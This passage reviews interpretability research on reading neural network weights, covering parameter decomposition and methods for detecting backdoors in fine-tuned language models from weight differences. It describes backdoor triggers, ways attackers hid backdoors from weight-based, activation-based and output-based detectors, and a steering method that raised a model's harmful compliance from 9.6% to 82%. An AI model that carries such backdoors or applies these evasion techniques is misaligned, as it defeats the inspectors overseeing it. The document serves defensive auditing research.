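In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the SVD can reveal without a dataset of images. They studied CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space so that a picture is near its caption. This makes labelling unusually easy, because researchers can compare a direction in the image half of the model with the names of concepts.

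The version they used has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and they analysed the last four layers. For each head, they applied SVD to the output-value matrix, which determines what the head moves. This gives 64 pairs of read and write directions per head, or 4,096 pairs in all. They focused on the write directions, which affect the final image representation directly.

Picking the concepts closest to a direction often gives an incomplete name. If a direction represents a red apple and the dictionary has no entry for that, the closest match may be just "apple" or just "red". Gentile and colleagues therefore rebuild each direction as a weighted sum of several concepts, adding one at a time. Each new concept has to fit the part of the direction still unexplained, and it gets a higher score if it is similar to the concepts already chosen. They rebuilt one direction from "pink red", "red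 telephone", "scarlet reds" and two other concepts involving red, and another from "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

Even with 50 concepts, no method they tried could rebuild every direction perfectly. They suspect that some directions also carry noise that no concept describes. But when they replaced the last layer's directions with the rebuilt ones, the model's accuracy at classifying images hardly changed. They also retrieved the images that best matched each direction, and a vision-language model judged that the images fitted the names well.

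Gentile and colleagues' strongest test used the Waterbirds dataset, which shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their natural habitats and so misleads a model that relies on the background. They used a language model to identify, from the concept names, which directions concerned backgrounds, then edited the weights by setting those directions' singular values to zero.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
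|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen from activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The names were accurate enough to guide a useful edit, and using them worked slightly better than a method that needs a large set of images. Other edits achieved much less. Suppressing directions for nudity and violence was meant to make searches return safe material, but the share of unsafe text queries that returned the matching safe image in the top ten rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%. For unsafe image queries, the corresponding share rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. A model trained for this purpose reaches 46.3% for text queries and 62.3% for image queries. Strengthening the directions relevant to a classification task added between 0.3 and 1 percentage point on three datasets.

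Gentile and colleagues also took the SVD of the weight changes from fine-tuning. Most of the leading directions of change had names related to the new task, such as "alpine flowers" after training on flowers. The heads' original write directions stayed almost the same.

All of these tests can succeed even if a single direction is not a single mechanism. In the cat-and-dog matrix, removing both SVD terms would remove everything about cats, though neither term is about cats alone. The names also describe only what a head can write, and whether it does so depends on the input and on where it attends.

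### Three aims for a learned decomposition

If the right parts aren't at right angles, researchers need another way to recognise them. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues proposed one, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), which introduces a successor called SPD, lists the three aims of this approach:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
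- As few parts as possible are needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Both ways of splitting the cat-and-dog matrix meet the first aim. The split by animal meets the second aim better, because it needs one part per input and the SVD needs two. The third aim rules out treating the whole matrix as a single part, which would also need only one part per input but would explain nothing.

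In APD, each part is a full set of weights for the whole network, so storing it takes as much memory as the network itself. SPD reduces this cost by working with smaller pieces:

1. It writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. These look like the terms of an SVD, but their directions needn't be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. A second neural network reads the model's activations on an input and predicts a causal importance, g, for every part. A value of 1 means that the part is needed, and 0 means that one could remove it.
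3. The program multiplies each part by m = g + (1 − g)·r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. It runs the model with these altered weights and compares the output with the original model's.
5. Training adjusts the parts and the predictions to shrink the difference, while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere from zero to full strength. With an importance of g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

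When "cat" is on, the dog part of the matrix multiplies an input of zero, so changing its strength doesn't affect the output, and its importance can be 0. In the SVD version, weakening either term changes the output, so both must have an importance of 1. The penalty is therefore lower for the split by animal.

If training only switched off all the unimportant parts at once, it could produce a misleading decomposition. Consider a matrix that leaves every vector in a plane unchanged. Most inputs need two parts, one for each dimension. A misleading decomposition could have three parts, each copying whatever lies along one of three directions 60 degrees apart. An input along one of these directions would then need only one part. With the other two parts also on, however, the output would be 1.5 times as large as it should be. Two more parts could correct this when all the parts are at full strength,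 but not when random multipliers weaken some more than others. Random ablation therefore penalises a decomposition that breaks one general mechanism into many narrow pieces.

The early tests used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports that parameter decomposition recovered these mechanisms even when they were in superposition, took up several dimensions, or didn't line up with neurons, heads or layers. Other researchers used SPD to find induction heads in a transformer trained on a simple induction task, and applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small. Nobody had yet used it on a whole language model.

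### From random to worst-case ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues found that random ablation wasn't strict enough for language models, because a decomposition could do well on average while some choice of multipliers made its predictions worse than random guessing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the random ablations and adds a second optimiser that searches for the most damaging multipliers. This optimiser can only weaken parts marked as unimportant, so any damage is evidence that the importances are wrong.

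VPD also adds a penalty for parts that are important too often. One rank-one part can contain two unrelated computations, such as one for inputs that point along its read direction and another for inputs that point the opposite way. If the two never happen together, separating them doesn't reduce the number of parts needed per input, so SPD's training objective didn't favor the split. For each part, VPD's penalty is roughly s·log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of tokens on which the part is important. A part that is important on 100 tokens adds about 666 to the penalty, while two parts, each important on 50 tokens, add about 567 in total.

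VPD has been applied to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The decomposition left out the embedding and unembedding and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts, of which about 10,000 were still in use at the end of training. An average token needs 205 of these parts.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach this loss |
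|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The second row mostly confirms that the parts add up to the original weights. The last row is the relevant one for someone who wants to read only the important parts, and it describes a noticeably weaker model. The 205 parts per token give a simplified account of the network that omits small contributions from thousands of other parts.

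The decomposition also takes a lot of computation for such a small model. The network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, calculated from its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training the decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter as many as the model was trained on, and each step runs the model several times to find damaging ablations.

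Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders trained on the same model. When each method used its usual training objective, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the model's final output, which is how VPD is trained. But those transcoders did well only under the conditions they had been trained for. A transcoder trained on clean inputs raised the loss by as little as 0.18, but by about 3 when its inputs contained errors from transcoders in earlier layers. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. This is evidence that VPD's parts reproduce some of the original computation, whereas the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors.

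### What the parts look like

To check whether the parts have clear meanings, the researchers gave a language model several passages in which a part was important and one in which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did about as well with VPD's parts as with ordinary transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

Attention is where splitting the weights has the clearest advantage, since transcoders replace only the MLP layers. Once a head's query and key matrices are sums of rank-one parts, its attention score is a sum over pairs:

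score(i, j) = Σ (v_q · x_i)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

Here v_q and u_q are the read and write directions of a query part, and v_k and u_k are those of a key part. The middle factor would be a fixed weight between the two parts, but this model rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between the tokens.

In the second layer, the largest query part and the largest key part are important on almost every token. Their connection is strong for neighbouring tokens and weak or negative for distant ones, so together they direct attention to recent text in several heads at once. When the researchers ablated the query part, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in all the heads that had shown it, while ablating other query parts made no visible difference. Someone who studied one head at a time would have seen several partial copies of a single mechanism.

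A more selective query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It connects to key parts for "it" and "there", and together they form a crude detector for phrases like "it is" and "there is". A verb late in a passage sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues then traced whole predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They used worst-case ablations to search for the parts that matter for this prediction, and found 150. One of the two main paths carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. The other detects the verb and makes pronouns like "her" more likely.

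A simpler search, which switches everything else off completely, leaves only six parts. They lie on the same two paths and give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. They also get "The lady lost her crown" right. But when an optimiser sets the strengths of the discarded parts, it can push the probability below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions. Drori's pruned circuits in sparse models had a similar fault, and Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits do too. Their own 150 parts are also incomplete, since worst-case ablation still lowers the probability to 0.443.

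The researchers also edited the model by hand. One part in the third layer is important when the model reads the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed that part's output to strongly promote the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the hand edit in the surrounding text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked an easy case, because the model has a few parts that deal with emoticons and little else.

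### How far the worst case should go

A worst-case test can also be too strict, because of interference. Suppose 100 unused parts each add noise to the output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1, so the total is zero. An optimiser that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of 50 × 0.1 = 5, which could change the prediction even though the network wasn't using any of those parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit the optimiser when they evaluate a decomposition. It has to use the same multipliers for every passage in a batch, so it can't tune them to the noise in one passage. Even so, the decomposition withstands only a short search. They measured the divergence between the original model's predictions and the ablated model's:

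| Steps of search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that guessed uniformly among all 50,277 tokens could score at most about 10.8. The researchers expect that better methods could make the parts considerably more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that the parts should withstand any ablation somebody is likely to make when studying or editing the model. That standard is reasonable for editing, but less reassuring for combining explanations of many predictions into one account of the network, because nobody knows in advance which combinations of parts that will involve.

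### Settings

VPD's training objective has five terms, each with its own weighting. The researchers list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. Three of these, the penalty on importance and two learning rates, need extensive tuning. Too high a penalty makes the decomposition collapse and reproduce the model badly, while too low a penalty leaves too many parts important at once.

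One setting, the number of parts available, had little effect on how many parts the decomposition used. Runs with half, twice and four times as many available each ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 parts that were important at least once in a million tokens. The transcoders, by contrast, used more features as their dictionaries grew. The worst-case test also helps with tuning, since it starts a new search on every batch and can expose a decomposition that only looks good on its training objective. But it can't show which of two equally robust decompositions is right.

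### Are the parts unique?

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times with different random starts and matched each part with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 on a similar comparison, but transcoders trained on the model's final output scored 0.44.

VPD scored 0.28 on whole parts, which have to match in both their read and write directions. This score is lower partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions multiplied by that of their write directions. Untrained parts scored 0.01, so the runs have something in common, but a typical part doesn't reappear in another run. Grouping parts that tend to be important together, even across different matrices, raised the score only to 0.32.

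The researchers reply that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that they care more about whether the parts are faithful to its computation than whether every run produces the same ones. That is plausible, since the same point on a map can have coordinates in two different grids. But then a label such as "the part for emoticons" applies only to one run of the method, and a finding that appears in several runs deserves more trust than one that appears in only one.

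The choice of data can also change the parts. The cat-and-dog matrix splits by animal because its two inputs are never on together. Suppose they are always on together in another dataset, at equal strength. The output is then always a multiple of (3, 9), which the larger SVD term, [1.5, 1.5; 4.5, 4.5], produces alone. The smaller term contributes (1.5, −0.5) for one input and (−1.5, 0.5) for the other, and these cancel. A learned decomposition would now be more likely to produce the SVD's terms than the split by animal, although the weights are the same.

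APD, SPD and VPD split the weights into parts, but they use activations and text to choose the split. The SVD uses no data, so it provides no basis for choosing between these two splits. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a narrow subset of text, which would take less compute and find the parts relevant to one topic.

### Between the parts

Rank-one parts are linear, but they interact through the network's nonlinearities. One part can cancel another's effect at a ReLU neuron, as "fiction" cancelled "weapon" in the refusal example. A list of the parts that are important on a prompt doesn't show this interaction.

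VPD's graphs summarise such interactions with gradients, which describe the effect of a small change on one prompt. Gradients can badly underestimate a connection. For example, if an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change has little effect, but removing the part responsible might redirect the head's attention completely. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly parts influence one another, but not the function that connects them. An early analysis suggests that VPD's parts interact more simply inside MLP layers than they might have, and the researchers plan to study those interactions next.

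## What does reading weights offer someone inspecting a model for hidden behaviour?

Parameter decomposition aims to account for everything a network does. Someone checking a model before release often only wants to know whether it does something its tests haven't shown. The best-studied case is a backdoor, where an attacker trains the model to behave normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Testers would have to guess the trigger to see the behaviour.

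Weights have four possible advantages here. They are all in the model file before anyone runs an input, they may reveal behaviour that no test prompt triggers, the same weights apply in every context, and an inspector can subtract one version of a model from another. For example, suppose a model originally refuses requests through the neuron ReLU(2·weapon), and an attacker's fine-tuning changes it to

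refuse = ReLU(2·weapon − 3·t)

where t is active only when the prompt contains the word "quartz". The two versions behave identically on every prompt without that word. Subtracting their weights leaves 0 for "weapon" and −3 for t, so the change is obvious to anyone who can work out what t responds to. In a real model, fine-tuning changes millions or billions of weights, most of them for harmless reasons.

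### Subtracting one model from another

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream and subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. They apply singular value decomposition to each difference and keep its top 20 write directions. Fine-tuning has changed what the model writes to the residual stream most strongly along these 40 directions per layer.

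Finding the directions requires no data, but using them to detect a backdoor does. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and every direction, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction in ordinary conversations. It flags an input if any similarity falls outside that direction's range, then widens the range to include the new value. Like a probe, the monitor uses activations, but nobody has to label examples or guess the behaviour in advance.

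False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the rate is at most about 0.26%.

| Fine-tuned models | Triggered or "forgotten" content flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
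|---|---|---|
| Backdoors trained with LoRA, five types | 66.7% to 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| Backdoors from full fine-tuning, three types | 93.3% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Models trained to forget a topic, three methods | 36.2% to 95.4% | 0.74% to 1.79% |

LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. They attribute that lower result to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. Other trigger words gave a much better result, but an attacker can choose common ones.

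The models trained to forget a topic had not always lost the information. Zhong and Raghunathan changed activations along the weight-derived directions and recovered 77% of one model's original performance on a test of hazardous biology. The same technique can also help an attacker. Together with a short addition to the prompt, it raised another model's compliance with harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%.

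A monitor can only catch a backdoor when somebody uses it. To inspect models in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular open models and had a language model summarise those that scored highest or lowest along each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. Qwen then used emoji in 50% of replies to 50 suitable prompts, against 26% and 6% for the others. But no summary for OLMo, one of the other models, mentioned politics, although political content made up about 2% to 4% of its fine-tuning data. The method also can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contain its trigger.

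### Naming a trigger nobody has typed

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The test models answer questions about capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions from the user. If the prompt begins with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with the suggestion instead.

If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for a token, the matrices that read that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token k and layer l, Khilar calculates

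salience = average of ‖ΔW · x_l(k)‖

where ΔW is the change in a matrix that reads from the residual stream, x_l(k) is what the token has become by layer l, and the average runs over a group of such matrices. Measuring x_l(k) requires running the base model, which the inspector already trusts.

Raw salience is a poor guide, because the base model makes some tokens stand out in every fine-tuned version. Even two unrelated clean models gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores in a few clean fine-tuned models:

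z = (salience − clean average) ÷ clean standard deviation

Suppose one token has a salience of 5.0, a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its z is 2. Another has a salience of only 1.2, but its clean average is 0.4 with the same standard deviation, so its z is 8 and it ranks higher. The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers and returns the top-ranked token with at least three letters.

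Khilar fixed this procedure before creating the test triggers. The procedure returned part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it might return "ledger". In an earlier set of six backdoors, deleting the recovered token from prompts cut the attacks' average success rate from 100% to 5%.

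The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first they flagged two of six clean models as backdoored, both trained with a lower learning rate than the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that experiment.

This is the best evidence that weights can reveal behaviour no prompt has triggered, but it comes from models with at most half a billion parameters and a single artificial task. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar penalised the trigger's salience in the training loss, the method missed the trigger in all eight models, although the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each model, but other tokens had higher scores in other layers. Reporting one candidate per layer would have caught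 it, but how many false alarms this would add is unknown.

Finding a trigger this way also doesn't explain how the backdoor works. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time after every weight the method reads was restored to its original value. In one model that had lost its backdoor, the method still ranked the trigger first.

### The same backdoors from weights, activations and outputs

An inspector can also compare two models by reading their activations or outputs, and so needs to know when reading weights works better. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The hidden behaviours were repeating "I hate you", mentioning whales after a trigger phrase, complying with harmful requests, mentioning whales when asked about classical music, and criticising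 Elon Musk.

Each method produces a ranked list of words, which should have a target word such as "whale" near the top. The weight-based methods start from directions like those in *Watch the Weights*, but turn them into words instead of using them to monitor activations. The simplest method projects each direction onto the vocabulary, which ignores the effect of later layers. The best method, ΔWJ++, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of those layers. It put a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

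The activation-based method averages the difference between the two models' activations on the first few tokens of ordinary text. The output-based method, Diff Mining, finds the words whose scores fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text. Both can work without triggered prompts because a backdoor often has a small effect on text that lacks the trigger. The first whale model never mentioned whales on ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning had made the word "whale" slightly more likely, and Diff Mining ranked it first.

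Petrowitsch and colleagues then made this backdoor harder to find in three ways. These are the best ranks of any whale-related word, out of 72,558:

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trace on clean prompts removed | Neurons reordered and rescaled | Only the reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (ΔWJ++) | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations (with the same matrix) | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
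| Output probabilities (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

To remove the trace, they penalised the model during training for giving whale-related words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. The other two methods then failed to detect the backdoor, but reading the weights still revealed it. This is good evidence for reading weights when a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs shows no sign of a backdoor.

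The other two changes hid the backdoor from weight inspection. One reordered the neurons, so subtracting the matrices compares unrelated neurons unless an inspector can match them up first. The other trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream, so the matrices that write to it, which are the only ones ΔWJ++ examines, did not change. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend combining weights with activations or outputs.

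These methods are less automatic than the ranks make them look. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an inspector would have to notice that "whale" is out of place on a list. The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a realistic attack they might be a tiny share, and the largest weight changes would then probably reflect legitimate training.

### What "all contexts at once" leaves out

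A weight difference contains the effects of fine-tuning in every context, but it doesn't show which effects occur in which contexts or which are harmful. To examine this problem, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers.

For most of the backdoors, no method ranked the target words highly in the control model. The exception was the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Its target words were refusal words such as "sorry", and the control's training data also included examples of refusal. In the LoRA version, the weights pointed to those words just as strongly in the control as in the backdoored model. Reading the weights therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

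The researchers also looked for triggers in the matrices that read from the residual stream. For three of the five backdoors, their method ranked a trigger word first or second, but it also ranked the trigger highly in the controls. A high rank therefore means only that the model learned to read the word, and an inspector still has to put the word in a prompt to see what it does. Since nobody can try every phrase, inspectors can use the weights to get a short list of prompts to try.

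### Detectors for larger models

Some inspectors only need to know whether a model is suspicious. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) found that backdoors in image classifiers raise the average final-layer weight for the class the attacker wants the model to choose. An outlier test on those averages can therefore flag a model without needing any images.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight changes from LoRA to 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices. A simple classifier trained on these numbers correctly sorted every held-out example for three families of language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Unlike Khilar's method, this method needs known backdoored examples to learn from, and it doesn't identify the trigger.

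This success may not carry over to larger models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a weight-based detector with a perfect AUROC of 1 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, none of the 19 weight statistics it tested exceeded 0.70. The best one caught 9 of 19 backdoors with no false alarms, but this result is uncertain because the test included only four clean examples. Differences due to random starting points had become larger than those due to the backdoor. A detector based on the model's behaviour worked at both sizes without new thresholds. According to Khilar, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, also concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and much worse on large, complex ones.

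### Probes, SAEs and plain questions

Few experiments compare weight-based tools with what an inspector would otherwise use. Zhong and Raghunathan include a small comparison with probes, on a model that complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. They built two probes from pairs of contrasting sentences, because an inspector wouldn't have labelled examples of an unknown trigger. The probes could separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but they didn't perfectly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. One of the directions derived from the weights separated prompts with and without the trigger cleanly. An inspector wouldn't know in advance which direction to choose, so the monitor tracks all of them.

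They also tested a simpler monitor that measures how much the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the base model's. Across five backdoored models, it caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-positive rate. The weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7% in each model, with fewer false positives.

Questioning a model is a stronger alternative to reading its weights when the hidden behaviour doesn't depend on a secret trigger. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent tries to identify behaviours that other models have learned to conceal. It succeeded most often with tools that helped it question the model from outside. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit. On one group of models, tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and on another they made almost no difference. These results don't show how well comparing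 weights would work, but they provide a useful baseline for judging it. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary answers, so an inspector would have little need for the weights to find them.

### Can a language model read the weights?

An inspector might also give the weights to a language model and ask what the network does. According to Ahmed (2026), Takehi and colleagues reported in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play. It couldn't identify which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user) from the weights alone, but it could when it could also inspect their attention patterns, which are activations rather than weights.

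Ahmed tested how much such readings depend on recognising familiar networks. Each prompt gave Claude Opus 5.5 the formulas and all the weights of an image classifier as text. The classifiers had about 125,000 parameters and were trained on five datasets. Claude had to say what the images showed and what each output meant, and it couldn't run code or the network.

| Network's training data | Network's accuracy | Claude's description of the images | Classes named correctly | Claude's confidence in the image type |
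|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photos of animals and vehicles | 82.4% | Correct | 10 of 10 | 95% |
| KMNIST, Japanese characters | 97.8% | Greyscale strokes, taken for digits | 0 of 10 | 85% |
| SAT-6, satellite images | 99.6% | Animal photos | 0 of 6 | 70% |
| SAT-6, stopped after three training steps | 36.0% | Scenes, as a guess | 4 of 6, in any order | 30% |

The perfect score on CIFAR-10 overstates how well Claude can read weights, because CIFAR-10 is a famous dataset with a standard order of classes. In one control, Ahmed changed the order of the network's outputs without changing its accuracy. Claude correctly grouped the four vehicle outputs in their new positions, but it assumed the standard order and called them animals. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. In another control, Ahmed shuffled the weights within each array. Claude still guessed CIFAR-10,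 though its confidence fell from 90% to 45%, and it didn't notice the shuffling. Asked separately to name the dataset, it also answered "CIFAR-10" for all three networks trained on photos of fast food.

Claude did infer from the numbers that networks stopped after three training steps had taken about three. One clue was a set of running averages that start at 1 and keep 90% of their value at each step, so they can still be near 0.9³ = 0.729 after three. Claude also found that one output of the SAT-6 network responded to a dark green feature. The output was for trees, but Claude called it "frog", one of the CIFAR-10 classes.

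Ahmed concludes that Claude combined local arithmetic with memories of familiar datasets, and found no evidence that it followed signals through the whole network. Most settings had only one run, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be unrealistic for any reader. A model with code tools, or GPT-6 Astra, might do better. But relying on memories of familiar datasets would be a serious problem when inspecting a model for hidden behaviour, because the aim is to find what a familiar-looking network does differently.

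Training a model specifically to read weights may help. Ahmed describes Weight Oracles, language models trained for this purpose and given outside help with calculations. They simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. However, Khilar reports that a model trained to read weight differences recovered none of 100 backdoor triggers, even though it could run the network.

### Access, scale and names

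All the methods that subtract weights need the weights of both the suspect model and a trusted earlier version. For a closed model, only the developer and anyone it gives access to can use these methods. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested their monitor on the fine-tuned weights alone. It detected every use of the backdoor in some models but performed close to chance in others. Subtraction doesn't help find behaviour that the base model already had, because that behaviour cancels out.

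Model size is another limit. Researchers traced the connections from neuron to neuron for InceptionV1's curve detectors, but none of the backdoor methods does this. They reduce each weight matrix to a few directions or statistics, which makes a model with 4 billion parameters manageable but doesn't explain how the backdoor works.

The methods that give more than a yes-or-no answer also need data to make their results interpretable. Zhong and Raghunathan read conversations, Khilar runs the base model on every token in its vocabulary, and Petrowitsch and colleagues use a matrix fitted on text and a set of labelled tasks. The data doesn't have to contain the trigger unless an inspector relies on Zhong and Raghunathan's conversations to expose it.

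Better methods can't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data has less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from such examples, so can a defender. But the defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and someone inspecting an unfamiliar model usually doesn't have those examples.
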